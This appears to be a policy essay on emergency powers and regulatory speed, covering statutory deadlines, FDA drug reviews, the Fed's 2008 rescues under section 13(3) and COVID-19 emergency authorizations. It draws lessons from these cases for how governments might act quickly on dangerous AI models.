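Congress often tries to hurry agencies by setting deadlines. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) compared how long agency actions took, and how much the public could participate in them, with and without deadlines. Actions with deadlines were only modestly faster, and agencies were less likely to use notice and comment for them. Congress does not choose at random which rules get deadlines, however, and this could bias the comparison. It would understate what deadlines achieve if Congress picks the rules it expects agencies to neglect, and overstate it if Congress picks the ones that everybody already wants.

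Agencies have also missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines, according to Mastrodimos (2023). Bertelli and Doherty (2019) note in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that agencies never issued some of the rules Congress demanded. Many endangered-species rules had to be final within a year of being proposed, but the Interior Department finished slightly under 60% of its endangered-species rules in that time.

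The FDA takes its deadlines seriously. Since 1992 it has had target dates for decisions on new drugs, under a program in which drug companies help pay for reviews. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months of an application, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

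In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of how this haste had affected safety. They found that approvals bunched up just before the deadline. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that between 1993 and 2004 the agency was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before the deadline as at other times in the review. Approvals had not bunched this way during the four decades before 1992. The trade magazine MM+M reports that 14% of the 97 drugs approved in those two months later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs.

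Ideally, an experiment would cut short randomly chosen drug reviews. No regulator would agree to that, but a deadline can have a similar effect because the application date sets it, regardless of the drug's hidden dangers. One review that would have taken eleven months may end in the tenth to meet the deadline, while a similar one misses the deadline and takes all eleven. If the drugs in the first group later cause more harm, the shorter review is a plausible reason. Researchers call this a natural experiment because an outside circumstance replaces random assignment.

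Here it does so only in part, since reviewers partly control whether a drug is approved before or after the deadline. They may approve the easy cases early and leave the risky ones until the end, which would produce more safety problems just before the deadline even if haste did no harm. Comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved just after it helps, because both were slow cases. But reviewers may let a deadline pass because they have found something worrying, and then use the extra time to deal with it. The 216 drugs in the comparison above include early approvals, so the contrast between 14% and 3% probably overstates the effect of haste.

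The percentages are also based on few drugs, about 14 in one group and six or seven in the other. A rough calculation of the sampling error puts the true ratio anywhere between two and twelve. The FDA disputed the analysis, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reports that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. The study counted only harm from approved drugs, not the benefit to patients who got a good drug a year sooner.

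Despite these doubts, a firm deadline probably leads reviewers to decide some cases before they are ready. A statute that gave officials thirty days to judge an AI model would put them under the same kind of pressure, but they could err in a different direction. An FDA reviewer can meet the deadline by approving the drug. An AI official whose hold is about to expire might extend it on a harmless model or let it lapse on a dangerous one, depending on which decision is easier to defend.

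### Who influences the result

Jason and Susan Yackee also studied influence, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). For a set of rules that had attracted little publicity, they recorded whether each public comment asked for more or less regulation, then checked which way the final rule had moved. Agencies tended to move towards what business commenters wanted, and more so when businesses supplied a larger share of the comments. Other groups had much less effect. This does not prove capture as defined here, because businesses may have sent better information, for example by pointing out a mistaken cost estimate that the agency should correct.

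Kimberly Krawiec (2013) studied an earlier stage, before regulators had proposed a text for the Volcker rule. The rule, part of the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Krawiec read the early comment letters and the meeting logs that regulators had published. Members of the public sent most of the letters, but the great majority were copies of a form letter with little for an official to use. Banks, their trade associations and their lawyers sent long technical letters and had most of the meetings. The logs show who got access, but not what regulators would have written without those meetings.

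Simon Haeder and Susan Yackee (2015) studied the review that the White House carries out before a rule is published. This stage is less public than the comment period, but officials disclose their meetings with outsiders. Haeder and Yackee compared the text agencies submitted for a large number of rules with the text that emerged from review. Rules changed more often when interest groups had lobbied the reviewers. This held when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. Lobbyists may target rules that reviewers already want to change. The researchers used a statistical model to correct for this, but the correction is reliable only if its assumptions about why groups decide to lobby are right.

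All this evidence of business influence comes from procedures that leave records, so it cannot show whether businesses have less influence over private decisions. Suppose companies win ten favours through a public procedure and ten through a private one, and researchers can detect eight of the public favours but only one of the private ones. The public procedure will appear to grant eight times as many favours, although both grant the same number.

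There is good reason to suspect that industry has more influence in private. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers public comment one of the best protections against capture, because opponents can answer what a company says and a court can ask why the agency ignored them. Steinzor (2013), in *Regulatory backlog threatens health and the environment*, argued that industry often wins at White House review with arguments that fail elsewhere, because the process is so closed. Both advocate stronger regulation, and neither supports the argument with measurements.

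The evidence shows that publicity does not prevent business influence, but not how much publicity reduces it. A fair test would follow the same companies and the same issue through both public and non-public procedures. Much of the information needed for such a test is hidden even in public rulemaking. Agencies must have a rule almost in final form when they propose it, so most of the bargaining may be over before the comment period opens, and studies that compare a proposal with the final rule will miss it. Without published comments, researchers could not even begin such a comparison for an executive order on AI.

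### Emergency powers across countries

In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored how much extra power each country's constitution gives the executive in an emergency. They then compared the scores with deaths in natural disasters, allowing for how severe each disaster was. They were surprised to find that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more power, since a government that can act quickly ought to lose fewer people. They favour the explanation that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen their own position.

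Reverse causation could produce the same pattern, even when a constitution is older than the disaster being studied. Countries that have often suffered deadly disasters have a reason to give their governments strong emergency powers, and they will probably continue to suffer more than others. Weak government could also explain both the strong powers and the high death tolls. More people die where buildings are unsafe and hospitals are few, and politicians who expect disorder in such places may write broader powers into the constitution. Strong powers would then be correlated with high death tolls even if they saved some lives.

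Controlling for severity only partly solves this problem. Common measures of a disaster's severity, such as the number of people affected, depend in part on how well the government prepared. Misreporting could distort the result in the other direction, since a government with wide powers and a timid press may report fewer deaths than occurred. A constitution also shows only what a government may do. If officials handled a flood under an ordinary disaster law, the constitution's emergency clause may not have affected the outcome.

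Better evidence would come from countries that changed their emergency clauses for reasons unrelated to disasters. Researchers could compare disaster death tolls before and after the change with those in similar countries that kept their clauses the same. But countries seldom rewrite their constitutions, and they often do so after a war or revolution that changes much else as well.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney followed democracies over several decades and found that democratic decline was considerably more likely under a state of emergency than at other times. Selection bias is a serious problem here, because governments declare emergencies when things are already going wrong, and those existing problems may also cause the decline.

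A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 20 of 100 democracies face a severe crisis. Decline follows in 30% of these and 5% of the rest, whether or not the government declares an emergency. Governments declare an emergency in 16 of the severe cases and four of the others. Among the 20 countries with an emergency, the expected share that declines is then (16 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.05) / 20, or 25%. Among the 80 without one, it is (4 × 0.30 + 76 × 0.05) / 80, or about 6%. Declaring an emergency therefore appears to quadruple the risk of decline, even though it has no effect.

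Researchers can reduce this distortion by comparing countries that suffered similar shocks, such as a terrorist attack or a deep recession, but responded differently. However, they cannot directly observe leaders' intentions. A president who already plans to rule without parliament will look for an emergency to declare, and in that case the attack on democracy causes the emergency. The decree still comes first in the data, so the order of events does not show which caused which. The definitions also overlap somewhat. A state of emergency may suspend rights that a democracy index counts, so part of the measured decline can be the decree itself and may disappear when the decree ends. Conversely, an emergency that prevented a coup would appear in the data only as a year without decline.

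Some of the association is probably causal, since an emergency decree removes checks on a leader. How much this matters for AI depends on the breadth of the power. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) counts 11 emergencies that President Trump declared in 2025 alone, and US emergency declarations can support measures as different as tariffs and military deployments. A power to delay one AI model for thirty days is far narrower than a power to suspend civil rights, and may not carry the same risk to democracy. An official could still abuse the narrower power on the kind of pretext that worries Bjørnskov and Voigt, by citing a safety emergency to punish a company that had displeased the government.

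### Ordinary samples and extreme events

Most of the rules in these samples dealt with matters like hunting permits and loan terms, and most of the disasters were of kinds that governments had faced many times. Averages from such cases can mislead when a rare event accounts for most of the harm. Suppose officials with discretion prevent one more unit of harm than a rule would in 99 threats out of 100, but 1,000 fewer units in the remaining one. Discretion then results in about nine more units of harm per threat on average. A researcher who studied 50 threats at random would have a 60% chance of missing the extreme case and concluding that discretion was better. A larger sample would not correct the mistake if it still included only ordinary threats. The same error could favor a rule that works well in ordinary cases but fails in the extreme one.

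The results that depend on how organisations work are the most likely to carry over to catastrophic AI risk. Officials under time pressure will probably cut corners on a model's safety tests, much as they do when reviewing drugs, and a contested rule on AI will probably take years, as contested rules on pollution do. The sizes of these effects are less likely to carry over. For example, the rate at which hasty drug approvals go wrong is a poor guide to the rate for hasty AI decisions, because drug reviewers can draw on decades of clinical trials and AI testers have nothing comparable.

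The share of cases officials judge correctly mattered most in the worked example, but none of these studies measures it for anything like a dangerous model. Governments could get some evidence by running exercises in which officials have a few days to judge models whose dangerous capabilities the testers already know. These exercises would not reproduce the politics of a real emergency, but they would show how often officials misjudge the models.

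## Financial crises from 2008 to 2023

Officials have had to make snap judgements of this kind during financial crises. In September 2008 they had days, and sometimes hours, to decide which failing firms would cause others to fail. Economists have since checked those decisions against the firms' accounts. The officials relied mainly on a standing emergency power that Congress had enacted in 1932.

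### An old power to lend

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, normally lends only to banks. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend to other businesses in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Congress added the section during the Great Depression, after thousands of banks had failed. According to Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, the Fed governor Charles Hamlin wrote to a senator on July 9, 1932 that many merchants with good collateral could not get credit. Hamlin firmly believed this but admitted he could not prove it. Section 13(3) became law twelve days after his letter.

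Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act set four conditions for the Fed's emergency lending. Circumstances had to be "unusual and exigent", and at least five members of the Fed's board had to approve. The borrower had to be unable to get enough credit elsewhere and had to offer security that satisfied the lending Reserve Bank, one of the Fed's twelve regional banks. Congress gave no test for when an emergency existed. Sastry (2018), in *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*, concludes that the drafters wanted the Fed to be able to lend directly to ordinary businesses in an emergency. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non Bank Emergency Lending* (2021) also reads "unusual and exigent" as deliberately broad.

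The Fed made only 123 of these loans by 1936, worth $1.5 million in total, and then made none for about seventy years. The power still existed in 2008, and officials could use it without asking Congress for anything.

### September 2008

The Fed revived section 13(3) in March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns was running out of cash. Investment banks relied on very short loans, so a rumour that scared off lenders could destroy one within days. The Fed put up $29 billion to help a larger bank, JPMorgan Chase, buy Bear. Skeel recounts in *Institutional Choice in an Economic Crisis* that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson pushed the price down so that Bear's shareholders would not profit from the rescue. Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* quotes former Fed chairman Paul Volcker as saying that the Fed had gone to "the very edge of its lawful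 and implied powers".

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank four times as large, lost its funding the same way in the week of September 8. Officials spent that weekend trying to sell it to the British bank Barclays. When that failed, they refused to lend to Lehman, and it filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15.

On Tuesday they rescued American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold protection against mortgage losses on a huge scale. According to Posner and Vermeule, AIG could borrow $85 billion over two years, at 8.5 percentage points above the rate banks charged each other. In return, a trust for the Treasury's benefit would hold 79.9% of AIG's shares. The Fed also replaced AIG's chief executive. Posner and Vermeule consider the deal a purchase in substance, although section 13(3) allowed only loans.

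Meanwhile, a large money market fund that held Lehman's debt admitted that it could no longer promise to repay investors in full. People use these funds much like bank accounts, but the funds had no deposit insurance, and investors panicked. The Treasury stopped the panic by guaranteeing the funds with money that Congress had set aside in 1934 for dealings in foreign currency. Law & Liberty calls this probably the most legally absurd step of 2008, but also a great success that hardly anyone regrets.

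On September 19 Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with no court review of the purchases. The House rejected a much-expanded bill on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell 778 points. The Senate added unrelated tax breaks and passed a new version on October 1, and the House followed on October 3. Congress had added some oversight and allowed limited court review, but it had also widened the Treasury's power to cover almost any security. The statute set how much officials could spend and left most other decisions to them. Within two weeks the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks, and by December it was lending to carmakers.

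### What speed achieved and inconsistency cost

The quick decisions probably prevented a lot of damage. AIG kept paying its creditors, the panic in money market funds ended, and Wheelock notes that the loans for Bear and AIG caused no losses to the Fed or taxpayers. By contrast, Lehman was not rescued, and *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (Ball 2016) reports that many economists think its bankruptcy greatly worsened the crisis and the recession that followed.

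Lehman is a poor control case, though. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* argues that the financial system was already too weak to withstand even a minor shock. By one measure, the system's capital shortfall peaked at over $900 billion in July 2008, and at least ten US firms had bigger shortfalls than Lehman. If so, saving Lehman might only have moved the panic to another firm.

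The harm from treating the three firms differently is even harder to quantify. Creditors who had watched officials save Bear could reasonably expect them to save Lehman too, much as the home builders in Kydland and Prescott's example expect the government to build a dam. Lehman's creditors lost money when no rescue came, yet officials rescued AIG a day later. Nobody could infer from these decisions which firms officials would save, so lenders had reason to avoid any firm that might fail next.

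Lehman had also asked the Fed to let its London subsidiary borrow from a lending programme for investment banks. Ball notes that the Fed refused but gave that access a week later to the London subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. This could be favouritism, or officials may have learned from Lehman's collapse. Skeel cites two studies of the carmaker rescues. One found that borrowing became more expensive in politically sensitive industries, and the other found that favoured industries could borrow more cheaply. Unpredictable rescues may well have both effects, depending on whether lenders fear losing their legal rights or hope for a bailout.

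Public acceptance of a legally doubtful rescue may depend more on who benefits than on how strong its legal basis is. Law & Liberty argues that citizens accept legally doubtful measures if they believe them necessary or trust their leaders, which fits the money market guarantee. But many Americans hated the AIG rescue, even though it also averted a collapse. The guarantee protected millions of ordinary savers, while the AIG loan appeared to protect Wall Street.

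### Whether the Fed could have saved Lehman

Fed officials have long maintained that they could not legally rescue Lehman, because the law required adequate collateral for a loan and Lehman did not have enough. Chairman Ben Bernanke told the official inquiry in 2010 that the Fed could have saved Lehman only by breaking the law. Ball, who examined Lehman's accounts and the records of two investigations, disagrees.

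In Ball's basic calculation, Lehman had about $570 billion in assets, realistically valued, and the same in liabilities. Of the liabilities, $115 billion was unsecured debt that was not due for at least a year. If all other creditors had demanded their money at once and Lehman could sell nothing, it would have had to borrow 570 − 115 = $455 billion, and it had $570 billion of assets to pledge. Ball thinks the actual need was about $88 billion, enough to keep the firm open for weeks or months. Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed programme would accept.

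Money and Banking replies that Lehman was probably insolvent, meaning it owed more than it owned. Lending to an insolvent firm lets some creditors escape at the expense of others, and it makes every other borrower look suspect. Lehman had shown its books to potential investors around the world and found no takers. Money and Banking cites an estimate that Lehman's net worth was between −$100 billion and −$200 billion. Since its liabilities were $570 billion, its assets would have been $470 billion at the first figure, just enough to cover Ball's extreme case, and $370 billion at the second, far too little. But some of those losses may have come from the bankruptcy itself. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he still could not say whether Lehman had been solvent.

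But in 2008 section 13(3) did not require borrowers to be solvent. Money and Banking mainly objects that a loan to Lehman would have been unwise, and says it lacks the expertise to judge whether one would have been strictly legal. Ball is also more convincing about what officials thought at the time. He found no discussion of legal obstacles in the available record from before the bankruptcy. Eight days after it, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds". He first gave the legal explanation on October 7. According to The Independent's *Bernanke*, he later said he had kept quiet about the limits of the Fed's power to avoid deepening the panic. But when the inquiry asked him for the dollar amount of Lehman's collateral shortfall, he did not answer.

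Ball concludes that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson decided not to rescue Lehman, although the statute gave that decision to the Fed. He also concludes that politics and an underestimate of the damage explain the decision better than the law does. The statute was worded so loosely that officials could use it both to justify lending to AIG and to excuse not lending to Lehman.

### The limits Congress added

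Skeel argues that officials who stretch the law in a crisis face consequences later. After 2008 the Treasury proposed to increase the Fed's emergency lending authority, but Congress reduced it in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The Fed may now make emergency loans only through programmes open to a broad class of borrowers, with the Treasury Secretary's prior approval. It may not lend to insolvent firms, and it must take enough collateral to protect taxpayers. Congress kept the existing words "unusual and exigent" and did not define what counts as an emergency.

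The Act also told the Fed to write a rule to carry out these limits. The Fed proposed one in December 2013, 41 months after the Act took effect, and the final rule applied from January 2016, about 24 months later (Federal Reserve 2015). The proposal drew fewer than a dozen comments, so responding to them can hardly explain the delay. Most of the time passed before the proposal, as Pierce's account of rulemaking would predict. The delay did limited harm because the Act's own restrictions had applied since 2010, as the Fed told Senator David Vitter (Federal Reserve 2015).

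The Fed made its emergency lending rule stricter after some commenters feared that it would evade the ban on rescuing "a single and specific company" by putting two failing firms into one programme. The final rule requires at least five eligible borrowers and bars any programme designed to save particular firms, however many there are. The Fed must publish its reasons and terms within seven days. Each programme expires after one year unless five board members and the Treasury Secretary extend it. The Fed said the rule would have prohibited its loans for both Bear Stearns and AIG.

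Skeel expected industry to do better from Dodd-Frank as a whole because Congress left 243 rules to agencies, and large banks have more influence over agency rules than over a detailed statute. A single rule that restrains the Fed rather than the banks is weak evidence against his view.

### Whether the limits held

The first big test came in March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted financial markets. The Fed quickly announced programmes to support lending to corporations, cities and smaller businesses. Seligson (2025) traces the legal basis of one programme, which bought existing corporate bonds, to section 13(3) and the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law. The programmes were open to many borrowers, so the ban on rescuing single firms did not block them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020) reports that the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, opposed any further limits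 because the Fed had to be able to respond "flexibly and nimbly".

The need for Treasury approval did constrain the Fed. In November 2020 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend several of its emergency lending programmes into the new year, although the Fed publicly said it wanted to keep them all. The requirement provided some check on the central bank, but it did so by giving discretion to a member of the President's cabinet. Congress had also banned any repeat of the money market guarantee in 2008, but when the pandemic created a need for one, it suspended the ban for the rest of 2020 through the CARES Act.

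Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. The law allows an exception if it would prevent "serious adverse effects" on the economy or financial stability. On Friday, March 10, 2023, California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, where 88% of deposits were uninsured. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, where 90% were uninsured, that Sunday. The same day, the boards of the Fed and the FDIC voted unanimously to use the exception, the Treasury Secretary agreed, and the government guaranteed every deposit at both banks.

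Judge and Awrey, in *The Administrative State, Financial Regulation, and the Case for Commissions*, note that neither bank was large or complex enough for regulators to class it as globally important, and neither reported large exposures to other banks. Skinner (2025) lists the power to rescue uninsured depositors among those that let regulators substitute their own judgement for Congress's. The Fed also opened a new section 13(3) programme for banks. Its 2015 rule required a penalty rate on emergency loans, but Judge and Awrey describe the programme's loans as cheap. Withdrawals from other regional banks continued anyway, and First Republic failed on May 1.

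Officials therefore obeyed the procedural limits in both episodes, obtaining the votes and approvals they needed. The limits on what they could do gave way more easily, once enough officials agreed that there was an emergency. One reason, according to *Guarantor of Last Resort*, is that a government cannot credibly promise never to bail anyone out, because the harm from a panic spreads far beyond the creditors who caused it. The central prohibition, on lending to save a single failing firm that is not a bank, was not really tested between 2010 and 2023, because no US firm like AIG came close to failing.

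Restrictions can also push officials towards worse tools. Dodd-Frank required Congress's approval before the FDIC could offer a guarantee across the banking system. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Moral Hazard Paradox of Financial Safety Nets* argues that officials without a strong tool for containing panic will be more inclined to save a weak firm, because they cannot risk letting it fail. The decision to protect uninsured depositors in March 2023 fits this argument, though officials might have protected them anyway.

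### Courts or clearer statutes

Two law students at the University of Virginia have drawn opposing lessons from these events. Saffarini (2025), in *Judicial Review of Emergency Powers in Banking and Financial Regulation*, argues that regulators have "cried wolf" since 2008 by using emergency powers without a genuine emergency, which encourages firms to take risks in the hope of a rescue. Saffarini expects that closer judicial scrutiny would lead agencies to save these powers for real crises. Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, replies that courts act too late to help and that fear of them could paralyse officials. In Menon's view, the major questions doctrine makes this worse, because judges who apply it consider the size of an intervention, and a real crisis calls for a large one.

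The lawsuits over AIG give Saffarini little support. Starr International, a major AIG shareholder, sued the government over the 79.9% stake it took in the company. In 2015, in *Starr International Co. v. United States*, the Court of Federal Claims held that the Fed had no authority to take the stake, but awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the ruling on the stake, holding that the claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018, almost ten years after the rescue, which left no binding decision on whether the rescue was legal.

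Judges had more effect in *MetLife v. FSOC*. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a panel of regulators created by Dodd-Frank, can label a company a danger to the financial system, which places it under Fed supervision. It did this to the insurer MetLife in 2014. A federal court struck down the decision in 2016 because the council had ignored the cost to MetLife and had confused other firms' exposure to MetLife with their vulnerability. The government dropped its appeal in 2018. Judicial review stopped a slow, preventive measure with a long written record, but did not come in time to stop an overnight rescue. If AI cases go the same way, a company could more easily overturn a careful advance finding that its models are dangerous than a sudden order against one of them.

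Little evidence supports Menon's fear of paralysis either. The Supreme Court had already embraced the major questions doctrine by March 2023, yet regulators guaranteed billions of dollars in deposits within a weekend that month. But few people had a reason to sue over that guarantee, and the Court didn't decide *Loper Bright* until a year later.

Menon wants "legible emergency powers": statutes, passed before a crisis, that define the factual trigger, the permitted tools and how long officials can use them, and require officials to disclose what they are doing from the start. One model is the Stafford Act, the main US disaster relief law, which lists the events that can count as a major disaster, from hurricanes to droughts. Another is the Defense Production Act, which lets the President control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material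 is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. Menon accepts that officials would lose the freedom to act when no trigger applies, but thinks the certainty that they are acting lawfully is worth that loss.

The Stafford Act and the Defense Production Act are less precise models than they look. The Stafford Act's list of disasters only gives examples, and the President must still judge whether the damage is severe enough. President Trump declared major disasters in every state over COVID-19, although the list does not mention pandemics. The Defense Production Act requires strict findings for only one of its several powers, and President Biden relied on the same Act for reporting requirements on AI. If Congress had drafted a list of financial emergencies in 1932, it would almost certainly have left out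 the kind of run that destroyed Lehman.

The parts of Menon's proposal on tools, duration and disclosure are more convincing, and the Fed's 2015 rule already contains versions of all three. However, the rule requires disclosure only when the Fed sets up a programme. The least transparent decision of 2008 was a refusal to act, and Bernanke changed his account of it within weeks. An emergency statute could also require officials to record their reasons when they decline to act.

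### How far the comparison with AI goes

The need for speed is similar, since lenders can abandon a bank about as fast as thieves can copy a model's weights.

| Measure | Clock starts | In force or announced | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 13(3) | Hamlin's letter, July 9, 1932 | July 21, 1932 | 12 days |
| AIG loan | Lehman's bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 | September 16, 2008 | 1 day |
| $700 billion rescue act | Paulson's request, September 19, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 14 days |
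| Fed rule on Dodd-Frank's limits | Act takes effect, July 21, 2010 | January 1, 2016 | About 5½ years |
| Deposit guarantee | Silicon Valley Bank closes, March 10, 2023 | March 12, 2023 | 2 days |

Congress twice passed an emergency law within about two weeks of a request for help, which is faster than its reputation suggests. The response times would be far longer if measured from the first credible sign of trouble, since thousands of banks had failed before Hamlin wrote and Bear Stearns had collapsed six months before Paulson's request. Members of the House also saw share prices plunge after they voted no, whereas a dangerous AI capability may stay out of public view.

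Regulating finance and regulating AI both depend on expert judgement about a few large firms. Specialists still disagree about what Lehman was worth, and they would probably disagree about how much an AI model could help someone build a weapon. Having few firms helps officials act quickly because they know whom to call, but it also makes it easier for the firms to reach officials. When Bear Stearns was failing, its chief executive called a well-connected lawyer, who quickly alerted the president of the New York Fed.

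Financial panics and dangerous AI models need very different remedies. Depositors run because they expect others to run, so a credible promise of money can end a panic, sometimes before anyone has spent much. A promise cannot make an AI model less capable, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A central bank that fails to save one firm can still save the next. Unnecessary intervention is also easier to undo in finance, since a borrower can repay an unneeded loan with interest, while a company that had to withdraw a harmless model cannot get the lost months back.

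AIG's directors accepted harsh terms in 2008 because the alternative was bankruptcy. An AI company would probably fight an order to shut down a model, so courts would matter more than they did then.

Finally, the Fed had prepared. Its staff had studied Lehman's finances from the fall of Bear Stearns until the weekend before the bankruptcy, and the Fed had already opened a lending programme for investment banks. Officials still underestimated the effects of Lehman's failure. A government that copied section 13(3) for AI without a comparable staff could act within a day but would have little basis for deciding whether to.

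## Pandemic authorizations and emergency orders

When COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020, the FDA had an expert staff and a statutory power, dating from 2004, to authorize medical products in an emergency without full approval. It used this power hundreds of times within a year, and laboratories and clinical trials later tested many of the products. It is therefore easier to judge whether pandemic decisions were right than whether the decision to let Lehman fail was.

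### How emergency use authorization works

US law normally keeps a new drug or vaccine off the market until the FDA approves it. An emergency use authorization lifts that ban for one product. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) sets out the steps. First, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, Defense or Homeland Security must find an emergency, a significant potential for one, or a material threat. The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations. Only after that may the FDA authorize a product, and it must conclude that

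- the disease is serious or life-threatening,
- it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective",
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and
- no adequate, approved alternative is available.

The second condition does the most to speed up authorization. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) contrast it with full approval, which requires substantial evidence of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. A drug supported only by laboratory work and results from a few dozen patients could not meet that standard, but it might meet the emergency one.

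The FDA can attach conditions to an authorization. For an unapproved product it must, as far as practicable, make sure that patients know the risks and their right to refuse, and that serious side effects are reported. It must publish its reasons, and it can revoke an authorization if the product no longer meets the criteria or if other circumstances make revocation "appropriate to protect the public health or safety". The agency says it can issue an authorization within hours or days if it has already reviewed the company's data.

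Unlike the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes, the authorizations have no sunset clause. Each lasts until the health secretary ends the declaration behind it. The secretary issued four COVID-19 declarations between February 4 and March 27, 2020, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*, and they did not depend on the separate declaration of a public health emergency. In June 2026, HHS announced end dates of December 26, 2026 for medical devices and June 29, 2027 for drugs and vaccines, according to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). The later date is more than seven years after the drug declaration took effect.

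Congress thus set in advance who decides and by what standard, and left officials to judge each product. The four uses in the table tested this mixture of rulemaking and discretion, not either one alone.

| Product | Main decisions | Evidence at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | First test authorized February 4, 2020; laboratories free to start using their own from February 29 | The developer's validation data | Official test failed in many laboratories |
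| Antibody tests | Sold without review from March 16; review required from May 4 | Makers' own checks | 167 tests off the FDA's list by November |
| Hydroxychloroquine | Authorized March 28 | Laboratory studies and small, weak patient studies | Revoked June 15 |
| Vaccines | Authorized December 11 and 18 | Large randomized trials | In use under the authorizations until August 2025 |

### Diagnostic tests

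On February 4 the FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one day after receiving its complete application. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) reports that the CDC made the test available to 115 laboratories. By February 10 ten public health laboratories had reported that one component did not work, and two days later the number was 26. An FDA official who inspected the CDC's laboratories concluded that the design was sound but that contamination during manufacturing had spoiled the kits. The authorization had waived the usual manufacturing rules, and according to *Invited commentary* the CDC shipped kits before carrying out quality control.

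No other test had an authorization until February 29. The FDA had assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were testing. It learned from the media that far fewer were, and the CDC confirmed on February 21 that only seven were. On February 26 the FDA let laboratories drop the faulty component. Three days later it allowed qualified laboratories to start using their own tests once they had validated them and notified the agency, provided they applied for authorization within 15 business days.

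The emergency declaration had tightened the rules for these laboratories by requiring authorization even for tests they designed for their own use, which are often the first available in an outbreak. *Proposal for a national diagnostics action plan for the United States* concludes that the requirement helped commercial manufacturers and slowed the laboratories. A Florida health official interviewed for *Preparing for the next pandemic* recalled that "we sat on our hands" for almost all of February. Florida officials had also heard that using their own test would put their federal funding at risk.

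Europe had no such bottleneck, and 38 laboratories in 24 countries could test by January 29, according to *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination*. Contaminated supplies also delayed testing in parts of Europe, so the CDC's mistake was not unusual. Contamination did more damage in the United States because laboratories there had no other authorized test.

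It is harder to tell how much testing the requirement prevented. In the first week after the FDA relaxed it, only seven laboratories gave notice that they would begin testing. That number reached 65 by late March and 245 by May 11. Few laboratories seem to have had a test ready, though more might have prepared one if they had expected permission. Many did not know they could apply. Samples of the virus, which developers needed to validate a test, were scarce until mid- to late March. *Proceedings of the Clinical Microbiology Open 2022* reports that many laboratories also had no experience with FDA applications. The biggest increase in supply came from contractors making the CDC's test, who released over a million tests in the first week of March and over ten million in the third.

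The relaxed policy also had drawbacks. The FDA later examined 125 applications for laboratories' own tests and found design or validation problems in 82. Some of those tests had already been in use for weeks or months, and nobody knows how many patients got a wrong result.

### Antibody tests

Antibody tests show whether someone has had the virus but cannot diagnose a current infection. The FDA considered them less urgent and wanted to save its reviewers for diagnostic tests. On March 16 it let developers sell antibody tests without authorization if they validated the tests, notified the agency and supplied certain information with the product.

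By the end of April, 164 commercially made antibody tests were on the market under this policy. Some performed badly, and others came with false claims that they could diagnose COVID-19 or had FDA approval. On May 4, 49 days after the policy began, the FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for authorization within ten business days or stop distributing. By then, it had reviewed only 12 antibody tests. FDA officials have since called the March policy "flawed".

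The agency also stopped relying on manufacturers' own data and had the National Cancer Institute, a federal research body, test the products. It posted the results online. An FDA official told the HHS Office of Inspector General that, to the agency's knowledge, the government had never before formally tested such products to make regulatory decisions. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for antibody tests that the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data.

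In February the FDA required prior review when the only authorized test was faulty, and in March it dropped review for a product that careless or dishonest sellers could easily make. It issued both policies quickly but took weeks to correct them. The FDA was slow to learn what was happening in the laboratories in February, and when it dropped review in March it gave up its usual way of getting such information.

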